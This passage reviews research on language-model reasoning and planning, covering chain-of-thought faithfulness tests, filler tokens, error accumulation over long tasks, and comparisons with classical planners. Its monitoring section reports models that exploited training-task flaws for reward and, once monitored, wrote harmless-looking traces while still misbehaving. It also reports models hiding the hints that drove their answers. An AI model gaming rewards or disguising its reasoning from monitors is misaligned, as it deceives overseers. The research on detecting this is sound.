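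GPT-5 Pro got furthest on Checker Jumping, where several models failed as early as the second level. In River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained fairly reliable, while the other four models often failed from the second level on. Utsho and colleagues conclude that reasoning models still fail abruptly once a puzzle passes a certain size, and that longer reasoning does not reliably prevent this.

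This is weak evidence about how far the limits have moved. Utsho and colleagues report results by difficulty level, not by number of disks, so we can't tell whether any of the models solved puzzles with more than eight disks. They also did not raise the token budget for larger puzzles, and they use the word "collapse" for any answer that is incomplete or that their program can't read. A model that ran out of tokens would therefore count as having collapsed, which was also the problem with Apple's largest puzzles. Their worked example of measuring four litres with two jugs stops one pour short of the goal, which suggests carelessness.

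Their claim that a sudden drop in success is a sign of pattern matching is also doubtful. They expect genuine reasoning to degrade gradually as a puzzle grows, but occasional slips at a constant rate would also produce a steep drop in the Tower of Hanoi, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Their own formula for the chance of success implies the same drop. A fair repeat of Apple's test would give the number of disks, stay within the output limit, and record where the first wrong move occurs. It would also need newer models, since none of these six was still among the leading systems by late 2026.

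## Whether the written steps do the work they describe: experiments to 2026

Apple's researchers read the models' traces to see when a correct solution appeared. Reading a trace reveals how a model works only if the text is connected to how the model reaches its answer. The connection could be causal, so that different steps would have led to a different answer. The text could also truthfully describe every important influence on the answer.

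Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps affect the answer and it includes every critical cause. They also require the reasoning to be sound. Most experiments test only one of these conditions, but a trace can meet one and fail another. A model that had fixed the six-action plan for the three-block problem before writing anything could describe its reasons correctly, but changing the description would not change the plan. A model that gets its answer from a hint in the prompt may write a calculation that leads to that answer and never mention the hint.

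### Hints, cuts and planted mistakes

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations leave out causes of their answers. They gave the models examples whose correct answer was always the same option. According to Barez and colleagues, this pattern lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned it.

Reasoning models mention hints that influence their answers more often than ordinary models do, but still leave many out. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints such as "the answer is C" in prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. In another study that year, Chua and Evans found that R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for the ordinary model V3. The two figures for R1 suggest that the rate depends heavily on the test, but the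 comparison with V3 is good evidence that reasoning training made the written reasoning more complete.

To test for causal influence, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the steps themselves. They used a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant. In one test they cut its chain of thought short and asked for the answer. In another they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. The last two columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where they intervened:

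| Questions | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic exam) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the science questions, the model could answer without the steps, and altering them made little difference. On algebra, the steps mattered much more. On LogiQA, the steps influenced answers without improving them. Some of the answers that changed after a mistake would probably have changed anyway, because the model sampled the rest of its steps randomly, and on hard questions a fresh attempt often gives a different answer.

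### Computation over dots

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the steps with dots and found no gain in accuracy, as Wei and colleagues had in 2022. But Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that models can learn to use dots. They trained a 34-million-parameter transformer on a problem called 3SUM, in which the model is given a list of digit strings and must determine whether there are any three whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every position. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

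The model reached 100% accuracy with dots before its answer and failed without them. It learned to use the dots only when trained on a mixture of dots and written solutions whose steps could all run in parallel. It did not learn to use them from written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones. This fits the theory that dots help only with parallel work.

By 2026, some large models benefited from filler without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on short problems that require an intermediate result. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Dots, numbers and letters in order worked about equally well. The gains were smaller on sums of two facts, and another model of similar size, Qwen 3 480B, gained nothing on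 addition.

They then looked for the missing steps in the models' internal numbers. For "the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon", the hidden steps would be 74, 6 and 80. Across many such questions, the first number tended to appear at early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the first two numbers were usually present but the correct sum was not. When they copied the internal state at the dots from one question into another, the second question's answer moved towards the first's, which showed that the answer depended on this hidden computation.

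The same study contains some of the best evidence that written steps do the work they describe. When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations in writing, each intermediate value became readable inside the network just before the model wrote it down. With dots instead of written steps, the pattern looked more like the model's ordinary single-pass computation spread over more positions.

### Endings chosen in advance

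A model can also start from an answer and write steps that lead to it. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the internal computations behind individual outputs of Claude models. Barez and colleagues describe one case, in which the researchers added a hint to a trigonometry problem that the answer was 4. The model wrote a calculation with an intermediate value of 0.8, which led to 4. The trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find a value that would fit.

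"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme without writing out the plan or giving a misleading explanation of it. Researchers had the model complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, they found internal signs of possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

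The rhyme study shows that a network trained to predict the next token can choose a later word and fit the words before it to that choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models had failed to learn that kind of lookahead on path-finding. But a rhyme requires only one target a few words away, and the study does not test whether a model can plan a long chain of actions that each make the next one possible.

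### Hard questions and easy ones

If models rely on written steps mainly when they can't answer without them, errors in the steps should cause more wrong answers on harder questions. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took correct solutions, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. The model's ordinary accuracy on these benchmarks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively.

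The researchers had mostly changed numbers on GSM8K and inserted false statements on the other two, so they ran further tests to separate the effect of error type from that of task difficulty. Changed numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on a BIG-Bench Hard arithmetic task, about 16 times the GSM8K rate. The researchers attribute almost all of the explained variation to difficulty. That seems overstated, because false statements on the same task led to wrong answers at most about 24% of the time. The 40.9% is also somewhat doubtful, because in one group of BIG-Bench Hard cases, human readers judged that the model had ignored the error in 40% of the answers labelled as following it.

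Even so, the overall pattern agrees with the 2023 results, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also links it to the tests with hints. In that paper, 58% of responses from Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, contained at least one step that substantially affected the outcome, but only 15% did when the prompt included a cue to the answer. A hint makes a hard question easy, so a model that does not depend on its steps in a hint experiment may still depend on them elsewhere.

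Steps within a single trace also differ in how much they influence the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated a reasoning model's answer after each step. The model typically went through several temporary guesses before settling on a final answer, often in a single step and well before the trace ended. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The later steps therefore contributed little to the answer, which had formed during the earlier ones.

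Deleting one step at a time can understate how much a model relies on its written reasoning. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) report that Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of GSM8K problems with written steps and 2% without them, yet removing any one sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. The model needed the chain as a whole but could evidently make up for one missing sentence from the rest.

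The evidence is weak for their larger claim that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes individual steps matter. They classify Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking such training partly because of how it behaved in the test, which makes the argument circular. Several of the companies involved also hide their models' raw traces, so the deleted sentences probably came from the visible explanation, not the reasoning that preceded it.

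### Mazes with the wrong working

Natural-language traces are hard to check because a vague sentence can reasonably be read in several ways. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models to write the records of a search algorithm, so that a program could check every step. The models had about 380 million parameters, which were randomly initialized. Each problem was to find a path between two cells of a 30-by-30 maze.

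The algorithm, A*, keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored. Each cell has a score *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is an estimate of the moves still needed, here the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, moves it to a closed list, and adds its free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it reads the path backwards. With the start at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), part of a record might look like this:

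```
close  1 3 c0 c3
create 1 4 c1 c2
create 0 3 c1 c4
close  1 4 c1 c2
```

Each line gives a cell, then *g* and *h*. The two new cells score 3 and 5, so A* explores (1, 4) next. The checker replays these operations and rejects the record at the first illegal one, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that is not on the open list. It also checks that the record leads to the same path as the model's answer.

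One model learned from mazes and their solution paths alone, and another from mazes, correct A* records and paths. A third learned from the same mazes and paths, but with the records shuffled so that each one belonged to an unrelated maze. The researchers later repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on records in plain English. These are the percentages of valid paths. All the training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops:

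| Model and training | Wilson | Kruskal (no loops) | Depth-first (no loops) | Drunkard's walk (caves) | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, paths only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Small, correct records | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Small, swapped records | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, paths only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct records | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
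| Qwen3-8B, swapped records | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

In the third row, the model writes a record of searching a different maze, which is never valid for the maze it was given, yet it then gives a correct path about as often as the model that learned real searches. Among small models trained on mazes with random walls, those that learned swapped records did better than those that learned correct ones, solving 89.1% of new mazes of that type compared with 56.2%.

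Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that records need not be meaningful to improve accuracy, and suggest that consistency matters more. When they mixed correct and swapped records in one training set, accuracy dipped, then recovered as the share of swapped records approached 100%. Another possibility is that the irrelevant record helps in the same way as Pfau's dots, by giving the network thousands of positions at which to process the real maze. The experiments did not include a model trained with equally long filler, which would help to test this.

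The swapped model may also have an advantage that has little to do with reasoning. Its record does not have to match the maze, so an unfamiliar maze is less likely to disrupt it. Formatting errors were the first fault in 36% of the records from the Wilson model with correct training, but only 10% of those from its swapped counterpart.

Training on correct records did not guarantee that the model would write correct ones either. On Wilson mazes, 97.7% of the small model's valid paths followed a valid record. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, path accuracy fell to 16.2%, and only 51.8% of the valid paths had valid records. But this standard is strict, because a single illegal operation invalidates a record. A record of 4,000 tokens contains about 800 operations, so an error rate below 0.1% per operation would invalidate half of such records. A record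 with one illegal operation could still have guided the model to the path.

The researchers then applied the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1, which raised accuracy whether or not the records made sense. The swapped model's accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, and its records remained invalid. The model trained on correct records of mazes with random walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on those mazes, but the share of its valid paths that came with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended only on whether the path was correct, so it did not encourage correct records.

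It is doubtful how far these results extend to large models, and the best evidence is in the lower half of the table. With Qwen3-8B, training on correct records beat training on swapped ones on all five types of maze, by 23 points on depth-first mazes. Training on swapped records beat training on paths alone only on mazes with random walls, by half a point. On the three types without loops, the model trained on correct records produced a valid record with every valid path. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with those from the small models, pointing out that training on swapped records greatly improved on the original Qwen3-8B. But training on paths alone improved on it just as much, so that improvement can't be attributed to the swapped records.

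Even the small-model result, like the earlier experiments with invalid worked examples, concerns what a model can learn from. It shows that meaningful steps are not always necessary, but not that a model trained on correct steps ignores them. Showing that would require altering the written steps while that model was solving a maze.

### New combinations of familiar steps

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) also trained models from scratch, to test how far written steps carry over to problems unlike those in training. The models had 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Their tasks used two operations on short strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning ABCD into NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning ABCD into BCDA. The models wrote the string after each operation.

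They changed the task, the length and the format separately:

- For the task, they trained models on some pairs of operations and tested them on others. Accuracy was 100% on familiar pairs and 0.01% on a new pair of familiar operations.
- For length, they trained models on strings of four letters. The models failed on three and five, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Models trained on one number of operations also failed on others.
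- For format, they inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. Accuracy fell as the amount of noise grew, and insertions did the most harm.

A model trained on every pair of operations except two alphabet shifts would get the first string, NOPQ, right and then apply the wrong operation. A model trained on only one order of the two operations used that order even when the question asked for the other. It wrote the wrong intermediate string but still got the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result. Zhao and colleagues call this unfaithful, but the step may have accurately recorded what the model did.

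Their explanation is that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and fails as problems become less like that data. They support this with a theorem, but it gives only an upper limit on the error for new problems, based on how much the test data differ from the training data. If the two sets have no problems in common, the limit exceeds the largest possible error, so the theorem predicts nothing.

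These models also had very little to generalise from. Training only on four-letter strings gives a network no evidence about how to treat five-letter ones. A model learned a new combination quickly when about 1.5 in every 10,000 examples were unfamiliar. The training method matters too, since Yuan and colleagues got new combinations from reinforcement learning on a very similar task.

Zhao and colleagues found similar trends after fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same kind of data. This shows that larger models can learn a narrow task in a brittle way. It is weaker evidence about how they reason on problems covered by their much broader original training. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody outside the companies that build commercial models can measure how far a test differs from those models' training data.

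### Whether to call the steps thoughts

Shao and Cheng (*CoT is Not True Reasoning*, 2025) argue that telling a model to think step by step only constrains it to imitate the form of reasoning. They offer no experiments, and their table comparing imitation with true reasoning is hypothetical. Their account predicts that models will fail in an unfamiliar system of symbols. But o1-preview solved over a third of the Blocksworld problems with random names, which is hard to explain as pure imitation of familiar text.

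In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) accept that intermediate tokens improve answers and may sometimes be meaningful, but argue that users can't rely on that meaning. In one study they cite, people who saw a trace or a summary of it became more likely to accept wrong answers. In another, R1's long traces were the most useful for training a smaller model, but people found them the hardest to follow.

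They also criticise DeepSeek for treating the word "aha" in a trace as a sign of sudden insight. In their view, the model has no inner state that the word could describe, and the only difference at the next step is that the model has one more token to read. That claim is too strong, because the network computes new internal numbers at every position, and Brauer and colleagues found that such numbers can hold results that never appear in the text. Researchers could measure whether "aha" coincides with an important change inside the model, but not by reading the trace.

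An incomplete trace can still be informative. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in which models' traces showed them exploiting flaws in their training tasks to earn rewards. A monitor can catch this without a full account of the computation, as long as some sign of the plan appears in the text. This is more likely on complex tasks, where the model needs to write its plan down. But when Baker and colleagues included a monitor's verdict on the trace in the reward, the models learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to misbehave.

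Jia and Mu doubt that monitoring works on hard tasks either, because errors spread through the steps before anyone can intervene. But a monitor can read the whole trace before software carries out the answer, and traces that strongly influence the answer are the most worth reading.

Kambhampati and colleagues recommend deciding whether to trust an answer by checking the answer itself. This is good advice in planning, because VAL can confirm that a plan is valid regardless of what the model wrote beforehand. But VAL checks only the conditions in the PDDL description. If a plan reaches its stated goal but also serves a purpose the description leaves out, the trace may contain the only readable sign of that purpose.

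## Carrying out long plans without a mistake: experiments of 2025 and 2026

A model can have a correct plan and still fail to carry it out, because one slip may ruin a long solution. The tall Blocksworld stacks and the Tower of Hanoi raised this problem, since both needed little planning but dozens or hundreds of correct moves. Since 2025, researchers have tested execution separately by giving models the plan in advance.

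### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. It gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and *H* steps with probability *p*^*H*. Setting this equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

For a success rate of 80%, 0.8 replaces 0.5.

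| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, *H* is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so making a tenth as many errors allows tasks ten times as long. That improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps, where accuracy might rise only from 99% to 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Others had drawn pessimistic conclusions from the same arithmetic, including Yann LeCun, who made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

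The formula can be badly wrong in either direction if errors are not independent. Suppose a model misreads the rules in one attempt out of ten and gets 10% of its steps wrong in those attempts, but makes no mistakes in the others. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, yet it completes at least 90% of tasks of any length. If the error rate instead starts at 0.01% and rises by 0.01 percentage points with every step, half the attempts will fail within about 117 steps, not the 6,931 that the formula gives for a constant rate of 0.01%. Neither the average accuracy per step nor a test of the first step alone can distinguish these cases.

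### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The model is therefore given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary). In one example, the first turn contains "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the total is 57. The next contains "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which bring the total to −39.

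The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving them one word per turn and not letting them write out intermediate steps. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce that result. Larger models went considerably more turns without a mistake than small ones, including small ones that had no trouble with a single step.

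Accuracy also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not just one early mistake carried forward. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a fully correct history, which they attributed to the longer text, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large ordinary models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

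Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It probably occurs because a model trained to continue text in the most probable way will continue an error-filled record with more errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar result for long answers. The length and correctness of the earlier text affected later accuracy, and adding errors lowered accuracy more than correcting errors raised it.

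Self-conditioning cannot explain the first mistake, however, because until then the model's history contains no errors. The horizon that Sinha and colleagues measure ends at that mistake, so self-conditioning doesn't shorten it. The effect matters more in tasks where a model could recover from a mistake, because it makes further mistakes more likely.

With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 models did not show the effect, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons: reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely text, and the software deletes earlier reasoning traces, so the model works out each turn afresh. Deleting old turns from an ordinary model's history also helped, which supports the second reason. Chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect in Gemma 3, but that comparison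 is uneven because the researchers had to leave the earlier chains in Gemma's history to keep it writing steps.

They then gave models all the words at once and searched for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column assumes a constant error rate:

| Reasoning model | Words in one reply | Implied error rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
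| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

DeepSeek V3 could not handle even four words without written steps, while R1 handled over 100 with them. These counts are approximate because the researchers ran only 20 to 50 trials per leading model. Numbers can be added in any order, so handling 2,176 words does not necessarily require 2,176 dependent steps. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of small matrices, where order matters. Models failed to multiply even two matrices without written steps and did much better with them.

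These results seriously weaken Stechly and colleagues' argument that perfect scores on single sums rule out accumulated slips in long expressions. Sinha and colleagues found that models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers separately. Accuracy declined slowly when the models kept a running total without lookups, and much faster when they did both together. A model can therefore master every component and still fail at the whole task, even when the prompt gives it the procedure. GPT-4-Turbo's perfect score on single sums is no longer good evidence that it hadn't learned to evaluate long expressions, though these results don't prove that it had.

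### Noise that crosses a threshold

In *A model of errors in transformers*, Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli found that accuracy on repetitive tasks typically stays close to 100% up to a certain length and then drops quickly. With a constant error rate, accuracy would start falling from the first step. They propose that attention picks up a little noise from irrelevant tokens, and that this noise grows with the length of the task. In their account, the model outputs a wrong token only when the noise exceeds a threshold.

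Their formula for the accuracy on a task of length *c* is equivalent to

accuracy = P( (*Z*₁² + … + *Z*_q²) / *q* < 1 / (*r* *c*²) )

The *Z*s are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. The parameter *r* measures the noise, and *q* is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Raju and Netrapalli estimated both from the data for each model and task. Their own formula uses an incomplete gamma function, so *q* does not have to be a whole number.

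They tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. One task was a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi in which the models had to write only the first *c* moves. The disks had randomly shuffled labels to prevent the models from reciting a memorised solution. The prompt gave the direction in which each disk travels and an algorithm for finding which disk to move. The model writes the move number in binary and finds the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, whose last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

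Accuracy still collapsed. The fitted curves reach 50% at about 37 moves for R1, 69 for Flash and 130 for Pro. For Pro, the curve compares with a constant error rate as follows:

| Moves | Fitted curve | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 98% | 71% |
| 130 | 50% | 50% |
| 260 | 10% | 25% |

Accuracy can therefore fall steeply without a sudden breakdown in reasoning. This partly explains Claude's results on Apple's eight-disk puzzles. A constant error rate predicted that Claude would solve about 64% of them, but it solved almost none. With *q* at 3, this curve predicts 24%, which is closer but still too high. A larger *q* would make the curve steeper.

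The good fit is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. A two-parameter curve is flexible enough to match many declines, and a version in which the noise grows more slowly fitted about as well on average. The formula also failed completely for Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods for different lengths, and the formula fitted once they told Pro which method to use.

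An experiment with multiplication supports their explanation more directly. They had Flash label each digit with its place in the number, to make it less likely to confuse similar digits. Judging by the fitted curves, the length at which Flash got half the answers right rose from about 8 digits to 17 with the new prompt, compared with 12 for Pro with the ordinary prompt. But the new prompt also changed the method of multiplication, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

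### A million moves, one call at a time

When each step has a small chance of error, checking the steps along the way can keep errors from spreading. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) applied this approach to MD5, a standard calculation in which a single wrong bit makes the result wrong. A model kept track of the exact state through 196 dependent tool calls, using repeated sampling to make the basic operations reliable.

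*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* took this idea much further, with a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi that needs 1,048,575 moves. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER, in which each call to the model produces one move. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call. No call includes the earlier history, so old mistakes can't build up in the context and cause new ones.

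The strategy is the puzzle's usual alternating pattern. Disk 1 moves clockwise every other turn, and the turns in between use the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1, so the model never has to choose between moves.

For every move, the system collects replies until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose there are only two possible answers, a right one with probability *p* and a wrong one with probability 1 − *p*, and that the votes are independent. If the right answer wins after *j* wrong votes, it must have *j* + *k* right ones, so any particular series of this kind has probability *p*^(*j*+*k*) (1 − *p*)^*j*. Reversing every vote produces a series in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*j*+*k*). The first series is more likely by a factor of (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*, which doesn't depend on *j*. The right answer's total chance of winning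 must therefore be greater by the same factor. One answer eventually wins, so the two chances add up to one:

P(right answer wins) = *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

With *p* at 99% and *k* at 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a million votes. Raising the formula to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of getting every move right:

| Accuracy of one reply | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
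|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | almost 0 | 35% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

The required lead in votes, *k*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need slightly more votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small ordinary model, with *k* set to 3, and it completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

This calculation assumes that the votes are independent and that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If a wrong answer is the most likely one at even one step, adding votes makes failure more certain. This may also be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped little when Gemma 3 had to add two words per turn without written steps, a task it usually failed.

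To reduce shared errors, MAKER discards replies that run over 750 tokens or break the required format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model failed to account for disk 2 being under disk 1, listed three "legal" moves instead of one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the token limit. Even with this filter, one step needed 18 votes. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13, but in some replies the model mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one and moved disk 13 instead.

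The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, which is good evidence that a larger puzzle doesn't make a single move harder when the model sees that move in isolation. Keeping the context short may not be enough by itself. *LEAD* (2026) compared shortening the context with separating the steps and found that separation contributed more to reliable execution.

We can learn very little about planning from MAKER's success, because people supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. An ordinary program could carry out the same strategy in a moment. The voting also requires exact agreement, so it would work less well in a problem with several good next moves. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had models break down multiplication problems themselves. With voting, the system got 95% of six-digit problems right, but that falls far short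 of finding the steps of an unfamiliar plan.

### Twenty-five moves along a corridor

Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reported a much shorter limit in *SokoBench*. They reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The player only has to keep moving in one direction, so a correct plan is a single letter repeated the right number of times.

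One experiment tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B on corridors of 5 to 100 cells, each in four orientations, with eight attempts at every map. Performance declined consistently once a solution needed more than 25 moves. In the longest corridors the models almost always failed, often after repeating the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

In the abstract of their January 2026 preprint, Monti and colleagues attributed this to "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity" and suggested that the models' architecture was the cause. The abstract of the journal version, published later that year, instead describes "non-recoverable error accumulation" as a model writes its answer in one pass, and points to problems with counting and tracking the state. Both versions report the same 25-move finding.

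The revised explanation is far better, because the corridor has no choices to plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave 197 correct river crossings in a single answer, which would be hard to reconcile with a general limit of about 25 moves. The preprint had already named miscounting as the main cause, and its second experiment supports this. GPT-5-mini only had to describe the map in PDDL, and a classical planner then found the moves. Just seven of 320 runs involved a syntax error, but accuracy improved modestly. In many of the failures, GPT-5-mini had described a corridor of the wrong length, which the planner then solved correctly.

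Reading the map may be a large part of the difficulty, since a long corridor is mostly a run of identical characters. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) cites an experiment in which leading models copied random strings almost perfectly but had trouble with repeated characters. Asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote 224 in one case and 79,984 in another. Models can count much more reliably when they keep a written tally. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models from the same range that Sinha and colleagues tested maintained a counter by writing it down and reading it back at every step, though inserted blocks of text disrupted it.

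Monti and colleagues suggest numbering the rows and columns of the map in future tests. If accuracy in long corridors then rose sharply, the 25-move limit would turn out to be mostly a problem with reading the map.

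## Leading models against classical planners, November 2025 to 2026

GPT-5-mini miscounted its moves along a straight corridor, but when Corrêa and colleagues gave language models and classical planners the same large problems, the larger GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 actions for a lift that carries passengers between floors. At a constant error rate, a model that completes half of its plans of that length gets only about 0.04% of its actions wrong.

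The first version of the study, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (November 2025), compared DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 with LAMA, a common baseline planner, and found that GPT-5 performed about as well as LAMA. The 2026 revision added newer Gemini models and two winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Both winners beat GPT-5, so only Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in the revision support the claim that a model has overtaken the best planners.

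### The problems and the results

Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the 2023 competition and generated 45 new problems in each, using the competition's range of sizes. The models can't have seen these problems in training, though the domains are public.

Each prompt contained the domain and the problem in PDDL, a solved problem from each of two other domains, a checklist of common mistakes, and an instruction to provide only the plan. It included no request for step-by-step reasoning. The models had no tools, so they could not run a search program. They had one attempt at each problem, and VAL checked the plans. The planners ran on a single processor core, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem.

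| Domain (45 problems each) | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile (robots paint a grid) | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic (a lift carries passengers) | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers (vehicles explore a planet) | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 |
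| Spanner (a worker collects tools) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport (vehicles deliver packages) | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 204 | 234 | 205 | 245 |

DecStar solved 227 problems, Gemini 3 Pro 233 and DeepSeek R1 157. Among OpenAI's older models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 none.

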